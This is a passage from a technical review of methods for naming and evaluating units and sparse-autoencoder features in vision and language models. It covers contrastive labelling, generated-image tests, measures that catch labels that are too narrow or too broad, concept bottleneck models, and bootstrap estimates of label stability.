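A unit's top images usually have several things in common, so a label generated from these images alone may describe the wrong one. Bouanani and colleagues tested whether adding similar images that activate the unit only weakly improves the labels. They chose 200 SAE features of a CLIP model and used six versions of the open model InternVL to write three labels for each. In one condition, they gave the model nine top images. In the other, they added nine of the weakly activating images and asked for concepts present in the first group but absent from the second.

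On average, the number of distinct labels among the 600 rose from 390 to 529, and the labels became slightly longer. The second set therefore contains at least 139 labels that the first does not, so at least 139 of the 600 labels (23%) changed. The true number could be much higher.

More varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate, so Bouanani and colleagues also checked them with their SigLIP-based correlation test on real images. The contrasting images improved the score for five of the six models, by more than 18% for the largest InternVL3. Some of the improvement may come from the instruction, which also changed, from asking for a common theme to asking for a difference.

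Meissen and colleagues got a different result with similar images. The table gives their F1 scores in percent.

| Non-activating images | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Chosen at random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar in embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Similar in feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
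| Generated to lack the concept | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

With GPT-4.1, contrasting with similar images was worse than using no contrasting images. With Qwen, similar images were better than none, as in Bouanani and colleagues' experiment, but random images were better still.

The two teams' results may disagree partly because they searched for similar images in different ways. Bouanani and colleagues accept only images that activate the unit less than average. Meissen and colleagues shift an activating image's embedding until the concept should be absent, then take the real image closest to the result. Their formula does not require that image to have a low activation, so some of the supposed counterexamples may show the concept, which would mislead the model. The two teams also used different scores, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

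Generated counterexamples worked well for faces, where an image generator can remove a hat or glasses without changing the rest of the image. For tissue and satellite images, where many concepts fill the whole picture, using them gave worse results than using none. Meissen and colleagues point out that "open water", for example, has no clear counterpart.

Contrasting images can also determine how specific a label is. For one feature studied by Bouanani and colleagues, the top images showed women in various settings and the contrasting images mostly showed men, and the labels consistently mentioned women. If the contrasting images had been empty rooms, "people" would have been a reasonable answer to the same instruction.

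### Evidence from language models

Labels for units of language models come from much the same procedure, with texts instead of images. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini writes the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public database of such features. The site also has labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so one feature can have several labels.

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, states that descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the model that writes them, but gives no figures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this sensitivity. It scored labels for SAE features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the procedure at a time.

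For each variation, they calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is close to 1 if every feature keeps its score and close to 0 if the scores are unrelated. The table covers two kinds of score, simulation and detection. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on each word or word fragment. In detection, it uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first, then Apertus.

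| What varies | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the finished label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Collection the texts come from | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |

Paraphrasing a finished label had little effect on these two scores, but choosing different example texts from the same collection made them almost unrelated. Another score, fuzzing, was unstable even under paraphrasing, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.27. None of these tests paraphrased the instruction to the model that writes the label.

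The table shows how stable the scores are, not how stable the labels are. Every paraphrase was scored on the same test texts. If a new choice of examples also changed the test texts, that change may have caused some of the instability. Van der Ben and colleagues found that labels stayed similar by two automatic measures of text similarity, even where their scores varied widely, so most labels may have kept their general meaning. But such measures can miss small differences that matter, such as the one between red and black lipstick.

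The same feature can get different labels depending on the input used to write them. In an informal experiment, the forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label 40 features of a Gemma 3 model from two kinds of input: the texts that activated each feature most, and automatic descriptions of the model's internal state on those texts. For one feature, the texts led to a label about the word "Redbubble", the name of a print-on-demand shop, while the descriptions led to a label about selling products online. Some of the feature's weaker activations fit neither label, including one on an article about an Indian bandit. This feature is not typical, since it was chosen because its two labels were among the least similar.

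A unit may not have one correct label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method, PRISM, that writes several. PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups of similar texts, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group. An earlier list described one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it several labels, including ones for quantities and for indefinite articles.

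To test a label, PRISM has a language model write ten matching texts, then compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on random texts. The AUC is the probability that a matching text activates the unit more than a random one. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the AUC depends on the number of groups.

| Groups per neuron | Best label | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
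| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The best label's score rises partly because there are more labels to choose from. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five scored 0.65, while the average was 0.52. The method's score of 0.85 is well above that baseline, so it finds meaningful labels, but its advantage over a single label is smaller than it looks. For SAE features of GPT-2 Small, the best of PRISM's five labels scored no higher than the single label from an earlier method.

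Changing the model that wrote the labels had a modest effect, with the best-label AUC ranging from 0.79 with DeepSeek R1 to 0.85 with Gemini or Qwen3. Changing the model that wrote the test texts had a much larger effect, as the AUC for the same labels fell from 0.85 with Gemini to 0.58 with Qwen3. That drop removes most of the margin above chance, though Kopf and colleagues call these scores "slightly lower". PRISM still scored higher than the older method with every model they tried.

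Another approach is to test the label while writing it. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them on the language model, and revises them. This makes the label less dependent on the first set of examples, but the agent still has its own instructions.

### When CLIP makes the final choice

Many methods use a generative model only to suggest labels, then choose among them with a CLIP-style score, so templates and vocabularies still matter. When Bouanani and colleagues added generated labels to their list of ImageNet names, more than half of the units in each of the four networks still got a name from the original list.

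One neuron in a ResNet-101 responded to natural scenery with trees. The candidate labels included the generated label "natural forest setting", which activated the neuron more than any other label chosen for it. Only the contrastive method at full strength chose that label. SemanticLens chose "outdoor scene", and CLIP-Dissect chose "dolmen", a prehistoric stone tomb, which barely activated the neuron.

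A mixed list like this also compares short names with longer generated phrases. Castro and colleagues found a length effect in captions, so some of the units that switched to a generated label may have done so because it was longer.

Describe-and-Dissect avoids this problem by comparing images with images. For each candidate label, it generates pictures with Stable Diffusion and uses CLIP to measure how similar they are to the neuron's top images. It multiplies this similarity by 4 for the candidate whose pictures activate the neuron most, by 3 for the next, and so on down to 0. The candidate ranked second by activation can therefore beat the first only if its pictures are more than a third more similar to the top images. The score doesn't use a template, but a candidate's wording still affects the generated pictures.

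CLIP's text encoder can also affect what happens after labelling. Bai and colleagues grouped neurons by comparing the embeddings of their candidate labels, and counted two neurons as similar if the average similarity was at least 0.8. Goodge, Hooi and Ng found an average similarity of about 0.75 between mostly unrelated class names in a shared template. Labels without a template may be less similar, but a threshold of 0.8 could still group neurons with different roles.

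## How can one test whether a name is correct?

A label such as "dog" is a prediction that pictures of dogs activate the unit and other pictures don't. Checking it requires the unit's activations on many images and a judgement of which images show dogs. The activations come directly from the network, but the judgement has to come from a person, an annotated dataset, an image generator or another model. Generators and models take the label as text input, so wording can affect the test as well as the label.

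### Units whose class is known

Each neuron in a classifier's final layer corresponds to a known class, so its label can be checked against the class name. CLIP-Dissect scored labels in this layer by counting exact matches or by measuring how close each label was in meaning to the class name.

Both scores depend on the wording of the key. If the class name is "postbox", the label "mailbox" is not an exact match, although it names the same object. The graded score gives it partial credit, but how much depends on the text encoder. Accepting every common synonym of a class name would remove part of this problem.

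Hidden units have no known correct names to test against. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, warn that hidden units may also differ systematically from final-layer units, which training ties to a single class. MILAN's main evaluation used human descriptions of the images that most activate hidden units in place of known correct names. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this unreliable because many units respond to several things or to patterns that have no name. The final layer is still useful for checking other tests, since a test that can't pick out the class name there is unlikely to work on hidden units.

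### Pictures drawn from the label

*CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis, needs no answer key. An image generator draws 50 pictures from the label, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. If $A_1$ holds the unit's activations on the generated pictures and $A_0$ those on the controls, the main score is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b],$$

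the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more. A second score, the mean activation difference, subtracts the average of $A_0$ from the average of $A_1$ and divides by the standard deviation of $A_0$.

*CoSy* checked the method on 50 final-layer units in each of four ImageNet classifiers. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. For six classes, the result barely changed when the generator started from different random seeds. But random names are easy to distinguish from true ones because they usually have nothing to do with the unit, so the gap in AUC doesn't show that the test can separate similar names such as "husky" and "wolf".

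The handling of ties affects the AUC of sparse features. The formula counts two equal activations as 0, so if a feature is zero on every generated picture, its AUC is 0. Versions of the AUC that count ties as one half would put the same label close to 0.5. AUCs for SAE features are comparable only if they are computed with the same rule for ties.

Generated pictures can separate things that usually occur together. Bouanani and colleagues studied a sparse autoencoder feature whose top images nearly all showed a spider, and several methods named it "spider" or "garden spider". Pictures generated from those labels activated the feature only weakly, while pictures of "spider web" activated it strongly. A person looking only at the top images would have had little reason to reject "spider".

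A low score can also mean that the generator drew the wrong thing. MILAN sometimes produces labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to draw, and *CoSy* suggests that this contributed to MILAN's low scores. Bouanani and colleagues could not use this test on their skin images because they had no suitable generator.

### The prompt for the generator

The generator also needs a template. *CoSy* compared five templates by using CLIP embeddings to measure how similar the generated pictures were to real photographs of the same class. The table gives the average cosine similarity for 50 classes from ImageNet and 50 from Places365, a collection of scenes, with the generator used in the main experiments.

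| Prompt | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Except for the painting prompt, the differences are small. The main experiments used the close-up prompt for networks trained on ImageNet and "photo of [concept]" for those trained on Places365. The comparison covers only how the pictures look, not how the labels score, so it is unknown how many labels would pass with one prompt and fail with another. All five prompts are also worded for objects. Other concepts produce odd phrases such as "realistic photo of a close up of striped", which may lower the scores of colour and texture labels.

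A label can pass a test partly because the labeller and the test use similar phrases. This was a concern with the SemanticLens ablation, and it also applies to the close-up prompt in *CoSy*, because one of the four texts that SemanticLens averages is "an image of a close up of {word}". Using different phrases would not entirely remove the problem, because the image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, encodes its prompt with CLIP text encoders and may use the same wrong sense of an ambiguous word as the labeller. A generator with an unrelated text encoder would reduce this risk.

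### Correlation with another model's scores

Simulation correlation uses real images. A CLIP-style model scores how well the label $t$ fits each image $x_j$, and the test measures whether the unit's activations $a(x_j)$ rise and fall with those scores. Bouanani and colleagues compute

$$u_j=\sigma\bigl(\cos(\phi(x_j),\phi(t))\bigr),\qquad \text{score}=\mathrm{corr}\bigl(a(x_j),u_j\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ gives the embedding, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation over all images. Over the narrow range of typical cosine similarities, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the result is nearly the same as the correlation with the cosine itself.

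This test covers the whole range of activations, unlike a test that uses only top images. But it is sensitive to templates, because it compares images with one another and a template changes the scores of some images more than others. In this invented example, a unit responds to dogs in both photographs and drawings.

| Image | Activation | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "a photo of a dog" |
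|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 1 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Drawing of a dog | 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Photo of a cat | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Drawing of a cat | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The correlation is 1 with the bare word and 0.83 with the template, although the label is equally correct with either. The template can also raise the correlation for a wrong label. A unit that responds to photographs of any subject would have a correlation of 0 with "dog" and 0.55 with "a photo of a dog".

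The choice of encoder matters for the same reason as the choice of generator. If the labelling method and the test both use the same CLIP model, the test mostly repeats the labelling on new pictures. Bouanani and colleagues avoid this by testing with SigLIP, or with a dermatology model called DermLIP for skin images. Even different models may share associations if both were trained on web captions, such as an association between Prague and arch bridges.

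The model that judges a label must also be able to distinguish it from similar but incorrect labels. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested OWLv2, an object detector that accepts text, on 236 pairs of phrases such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". Only one phrase in each pair fit the image. OWLv2 accepted 99.6% of the correct phrases and 97.0% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 89.4% and 19.5%, respectively, but had an advantage because it had also generated the phrases. A judge with OWLv2's weakness would accept "dog jumping" as the label for a unit that responds to any dog with a frisbee.

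The choice of test can change which labelling method looks best. The table compares four methods that Bouanani and colleagues ran with the same word list, with results averaged over two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders. Linear Explanations models a unit's activations over many images as a weighted combination of concepts.

| Method | Activation on generated pictures (%) | AUC | Simulation correlation (%) |
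|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| SemanticLens | 35.7 | 0.81 | 23.3 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 40.9 | 0.87 | 24.2 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1 | 0.87 | 27.6 |

Linear Explanations clearly leads on correlation but scores below CLIP-Dissect on activation. Bouanani and colleagues attribute its lead to its training, which already fits labels to the full range of activations. INVERT has a similar advantage under *CoSy* because it chooses the label with the highest AUC on annotated images. A fair comparison therefore needs at least one test that none of the methods optimises.

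### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Most wrong labels cover either only part of what a unit responds to or more than it responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds to pets. Recall is the share of activating images that the label fits. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. IoU, the ratio that Network Dissection uses, is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

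| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, recall is as high for the label "animal" as for "pet", and precision is as high for "dog" or "cat" as for "pet". The most common human test in effect measures recall. Raters see a unit's top images and decide whether the label fits, and "animal" fits every picture of a pet. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study whose measure could detect both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow.

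Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for any measure of how well a label fits a unit. Both start with the correct list of images that show the unit's concept. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random other images, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. They count a measure as passing if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

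The table combines a calculation with their results. The "ideal unit" columns apply each definition to a unit that responds to exactly the right images, which make up one in every thousand, so the correct label scores 1. The "real units" columns give the share of units whose score fell, averaged over eight sets of units from image and language models.

| Measure | Ideal unit, too narrow | Ideal unit, too broad | Real units, too narrow | Real units, too broad |
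|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, with the label predicting activation | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, with activation predicting the label, as in *CoSy* | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
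| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Of these eight, only IoU and correlation pass. Cosine similarity, the F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which the table omits, also pass. WPMI, a simpler form of CLIP-Dissect's scoring rule, passes with some settings and fails with others.

Most of the failures occur because units rarely activate. When 999 of 1,000 images neither activate the unit nor show the concept, a measure that counts them all as correct hardly changes when the label gets worse. For units that activate on more than a tenth of images, every measure except recall detected the extra labels. SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so the problem is most serious for them.

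A good measure can become unreliable because of how images are sampled. To save money, researchers often test a label on a mix of top images and random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues did this, correlation detected overly broad labels for only 60% of real units, because the excess of top images made it behave more like recall. Weighting the images to undo the oversampling would correct this.

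They also compared the measures on units with known concepts. They used each measure to score every pair of unit and candidate name, then checked how well it ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, the AUC of *CoSy* 0.76 and recall 0.67. Correlation fell to 0.66 on the mixed sample.

### Why generated pictures favour narrow labels

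A test with generated pictures counts them as showing the concept and the control photographs as not showing it, but some of the photographs do show it. The record is therefore incomplete, as in the missing-labels test. This would lower a correct label's score on a measure that is sensitive to missing labels, so researchers use the AUC or the average activation, which are less sensitive to them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, these measures also let labels that are too narrow pass.

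If a unit responds equally to all dogs, pictures of beagles activate it as strongly as pictures of dogs in general. A score that depends only on average activation is therefore as high for "beagle" as for "dog". The score that Dreyer and colleagues used for SemanticLens has this weakness.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score. Alternatively, a separate model could classify every image, generated or real, by whether it shows the concept. That would fill in missing annotations, but the result would depend on how the model interprets the label.

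### How the vocabulary interacts with the test

Coarse vocabularies produce labels that are too broad but still pass tests based on recall. If the list contains only "animal", "plant" and "vehicle", the pet unit will probably be labeled "animal", and raters will agree that every top image shows one. The same label would have an IoU of 0.5, which shows that it fits poorly but not which word is missing. Oikarinen and Weng's estimate of how many neurons are interpretable relied on human ratings of top images, so it may include units whose names are too broad.

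Detailed vocabularies carry the opposite risk, that a label may describe only some of what a unit responds to, and tests with generated pictures are worse at detecting this. When Bouanani and colleagues added specific candidates to their list, activation scores rose for most networks, while correlation barely changed. Part of the rise may come from such labels, because the activation score doesn't penalise them for what they leave out.

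To compare a short list with a long one, a user should therefore use a measure that detects both errors, or report both recall and precision. If a new list raises precision but lowers recall, its labels are narrower and may not be better.

### Accurate classifiers built on meaningless concepts

Concept bottleneck models provide another, indirect kind of evidence for names. These classifiers first score an image for a list of named concepts, such as "wings" or "a long tail", and then predict the class from those scores alone. The names are supposed to make each prediction understandable. Rao and colleagues developed Discover-then-Name for models of this kind. High classification accuracy does not prove that a model's concepts have the right names.

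Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by replacing the concepts with irrelevant text. One list contained nouns, verbs and adjectives from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". Another had 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "psybxtfoxqxlw". For comparison, they used concepts that GPT-3 wrote for the classes. They trained a layer to predict a CLIP-style model's similarity scores for each concept from a ResNet-50's image features, then trained a classifier on that layer's output.

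On ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the model with Roman-law terms and the model with random strings each classified over 85% of images correctly. A classifier trained directly on the image features, without concepts, reached 91.3%.

The reason is algebraic. If $f(x)$ is the image's feature vector, $W_C$ turns it into concept scores and $W_F$ turns those into class scores, then the model computes

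$$W_F W_C f(x).$$

Applying two matrices in a row is equivalent to applying one. Suppose a matrix $W_C^{+}$ recovers $f(x)$ from the concept scores. Then for any ordinary classifier $W$, setting $W_F=W W_C^{+}$ gives exactly the same predictions. The concept scores are just another set of coordinates for $f(x)$, so this result doesn't depend on what the concepts are named. Shi and colleagues also note that a large enough layer of random weights can replace the concept scores.

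Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear step between the image features and the concept scores, which prevents the two matrices from merging. With this change, a model reached about 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 using relevant concepts, and random strings lowered that by about 25 points. The model must therefore still have classified roughly 60% of images correctly with random strings, where guessing would give 1%. The choice of concepts affects accuracy in this design, but accuracy well above chance still isn't evidence that the concepts mean anything.

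This is similar to WaffleCLIP's result with random descriptors, but the argument here is stronger because a finished bottleneck model doesn't use the names to make predictions. If someone swapped "wings" and "wheels" in the list of names after training, every prediction would stay the same.

### A measure of the concept list

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to assess a list before training. They calculate each image's similarity to every concept, standardise the values, keep the 100 highest, and convert them into probabilities $p_k$ with the softmax function. The measure is the average over images of the entropy,

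$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{100}p_k\log p_k.$$

The score is 0 if one concept takes all the probability and 4.605 if all 100 share it equally. A relevant list should contain a few concepts that stand out for each image, so lower values are better. The table shows results for two encoders, CLIP and SAIL, the CLIP-style model used in the paper's main experiments. CUB is a dataset of bird species.

| Encoder | Images | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
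|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | ImageNet100 | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| SAIL | CUB | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| SAIL | Places365 | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| CLIP | ImageNet100 | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| CLIP | CUB | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| CLIP | Places365 | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the relevant concepts have the lowest entropy on all three datasets. With CLIP, their entropy matches that of the Roman law concepts on ImageNet100 and is slightly higher on birds and scenes. The CLIP results contradict Tapli and colleagues' description of the separation as clear for every encoder they tried. CLIP does separate real words from random strings, but that helps little in choosing between two lists of real words.

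Tapli and colleagues' attempt to clean up a list was also weak. They mixed random words into a list of bird attributes until they made up 25% of it, then removed the entries whose removal lowered the entropy most. Only 17.9% of the removed entries were random words, so the procedure removed genuine attributes at a higher rate than random words. Tapli and colleagues count this as a success because the share was 13.7% when they removed entries at random, but random removal should give about 25%.

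Even with a suitable encoder, the measure evaluates the vocabulary as a whole. It might help a user notice that the vocabulary doesn't suit the probing images, but it can't be used to check whether a particular unit has the right name.

### Choosing concepts at random

Shi and colleagues tested how much it matters which concepts are selected when all of them are relevant. Their model converts both images and class names into scores for the same concepts and compares the two sets of scores. They ranked the concepts by how strongly the class names activated them, kept the highest-ranked ones, and retrained the model. They then repeated this with the same number of concepts chosen at random from the same list. The table shows accuracy in percent.

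| Dataset | Concepts kept | Ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 500 | 69.33 | 64.69 |
| | 1,000 | 77.54 | 74.61 |
| | 2,000 | 80.38 | 80.01 |
| | 3,000 | 80.89 | 81.51 |
| | All 4,751 | 81.74 | |
| CUB | 50 | 38.62 | 10.92 |
| | 100 | 48.08 | 24.25 |
| | 200 | 60.16 | 65.54 |
| | 300 | 70.74 | 72.44 |
| | All 370 | 76.46 | |

Ranking helps a great deal when only a few concepts can be selected, but random choice does as well or better for larger selections. Shi and colleagues attribute the result for birds to coverage. With 50 concepts, 45% of bird images showed at least one ranked concept and 23% showed at least one random concept. With 200, the random selection covered slightly more images.

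The paper states that the comparison tests whether the vocabulary is relevant, not whether each score matches its name. A separate audit checked the names of 60 concepts from the bird model. GPT-4o was shown each concept's name with two groups of images, one that strongly activated the concept and one chosen at random. It judged that the name matched 67% of the strongly activating groups and 31% of the random ones. So about a third of the names did not fit even the images that activated their concept most, in a model with 76% accuracy. The audit has the same weakness as human ratings of top images, because a name that is too broad would pass.

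Shi and colleagues also raised the scores of the concepts that OWLv2 had detected in each test image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. When they shuffled the link between detected concepts and scores, accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on birds. Shuffling is a useful control because its result, unlike accuracy alone, depends on whether the names match the scores. However, for the training images, OWLv2 searched only for concepts listed under the correct class. If it did the same for the test images, the detected concepts partly revealed the correct class, and some of the improvement is not evidence that the names are correct.

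## How can the stability of a label be measured and reported?

A label is stable if it stays the same when someone repeats the procedure with other, equally reasonable images, words or templates. The theory is most advanced for images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a label as an estimate from a random sample of images, so they can calculate how large the sample has to be. Templates and vocabularies are not random samples, so a user has to try several and count how many labels change.

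### Measured and true similarity

Yan and colleagues describe a unit as a function $f(x)$ that gives an activation for each image $x$, and a word as a function $c(x)$ that gives the probability that the image shows the concept. A labelling method measures how similar the two functions are on $n$ probing images. The true similarity is the value the method would measure on unlimited images of the same kind. The method can choose a word because it happens to fit the sample unusually well, just as a classifier can fit its training images better than new ones.

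The calculation is simplest for accuracy, the share of images on which $f$ and $c$ agree when both are reduced to yes or no. For a single word, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured accuracy is likely to be from the true one. To cover a list of $|C|$ words, Yan and colleagues divide the permitted probability of failure, $\delta$, equally among them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is then no larger than

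$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every word on the list at once. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $r$ is 0.023 for 1,000 candidates and 0.026 for 20,000. The length of the list matters so little because it appears only inside the logarithm.

The best word's accuracy may come out too low by $r$, and a rival's too high by $r$. The chosen word can therefore be worse than the best one by up to $2r$, or 0.052 with 20,000 candidates. To guarantee that the best word wins, its true margin $\Delta$ over every rival must exceed $2r$, which requires about

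$$n=\frac{2\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

images. The table gives the result for 95% confidence.

| True margin | 1,000 candidates | 20,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,100 images | 2,700 images |
| 0.01 | 210,000 images | 270,000 images |

A vocabulary 20 times as large requires only 28% more images, but a margin one tenth as large requires 100 times as many images. A long word list therefore increases the number of images needed mainly by adding near-synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch", whose true scores hardly differ.

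These figures are for the worst case. Near-synonyms fit mostly the same images, so their errors largely cancel when their scores are subtracted. If two words disagree on 2% of images, and the better word is right on three quarters of those, the margin is again 0.01. But a rough calculation with the normal distribution shows that about 4,000 images are needed instead of 270,000, even allowing for 20,000 such rivals.

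### The choice of measure

In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy had the smallest error for a given number of images, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it is a poor measure for rarely active units. If a unit responds perfectly to a concept that appears in one image out of 1,000, a label that covers only half of those images loses 0.0005 in accuracy. With a margin that small, telling the two labels apart would take 109 million images according to the formula.

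IoU, the overlap measure from Network Dissection, has a much larger error because only images that activate the unit or show the concept count towards the sample size. But the margin between the same two labels is 0.5 in IoU, so about 109 counted images are enough. That requires roughly 109,000 images in total, a thousand times fewer than for accuracy. The number of images needed therefore depends on the size of the error relative to the margin.

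Rare concepts are a particular problem for AUROC because its error grows as the share of images showing the concept shrinks. For a concept that appears in one image out of 1,000, with 10,000 images and 20,000 candidates, the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is too loose to be useful, though AUROC may do better in practice.

Yan and colleagues found no such formula for correlation or for WPMI, the simpler relative of CLIP-Dissect's scoring rule. In tests on artificial data and on ImageNet, the errors of both still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as they do for accuracy. CLIP-Dissect's errors probably shrink at roughly this rate too, but the sample sizes in the table don't apply to it.

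### What more images cannot fix

The guarantee applies only to comparisons between the chosen word and other words on the list, so it can't show whether the vocabulary is adequate. If a unit responds to mug handles and the list includes "mug" but not "handle", a larger sample will confirm "mug" with greater certainty.

It doesn't cover templates or encoders either. In a CLIP-based method, $c(x)$ is CLIP's score for how well a particular sentence fits the image. A different template gives a different function, with its own true similarity to the unit. If CLIP matches "crane" to the machine in one template and to the bird in another, using a million images will make both similarity estimates more precise but won't bring them closer together.

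### A set of labels in place of one

The true margin of a hidden unit is unknown, so Yan and colleagues also measure stability directly. They use the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the existing images.

1. Draw $n$ images at random from the $n$ probing images, putting each one back before the next draw. Some images then appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all.
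2. Label the unit using this resample.
3. Repeat this $K$ times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until they account for at least $t$ of the $K$ runs.

The user reports the whole set. If it contains only "dog", the label doesn't depend on which images were sampled, whereas a set of seven words shows a lot of uncertainty that a single label would have hidden.

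Yan and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 with $K=100$ and $t=95$. Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic". CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for one neuron. They also compared the methods on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt). The table shows how often the most frequent label appeared and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over units.

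| Network | Top label wins, CLIP-Dissect | Top label wins, Network Dissection | Labels needed, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed, Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.93 | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.61 | 6.99 |

Even the ResNet-50 result for CLIP-Dissect shows considerable instability. If a unit's top label wins 67 of 100 runs, two new resamples would give it different labels about half the time, even with the same word list, template and encoder. Some of these label changes are probably between near-synonyms, since the method counts every different word as a different label.

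Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it also uses the concept's position within the image. On ConvNeXt, however, it is much less stable than the other method. Vocabulary may also explain part of the difference between the methods. The labels "fostering" and "bibliographic" evidently come from a longer list than Broden's, with more closely competing labels. For some further ResNet-50 examples, Yan and colleagues gave both methods Broden's images and concepts, but they do not say whether the averages in the table use the same list for both.

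They also derive a guarantee that the set contains the best word. The reasoning is that a word left out of the set can have won at most $K-t$ runs, or 5 of the 100. Let $p$ be the probability that a single run chooses the wrong word. If the runs are independent, the set $S$ contains the best word $c^*$ with probability

$$P(c^*\in S)\ge\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\binom{K}{i}p^i(1-p)^{K-i}.$$

The formula printed in the paper stops the sum much earlier, at $K-k(S)-1$, where $k(S)$ is the number of runs that the set accounts for. That can't be the intended limit, because the guarantee would get weaker as the set got larger.

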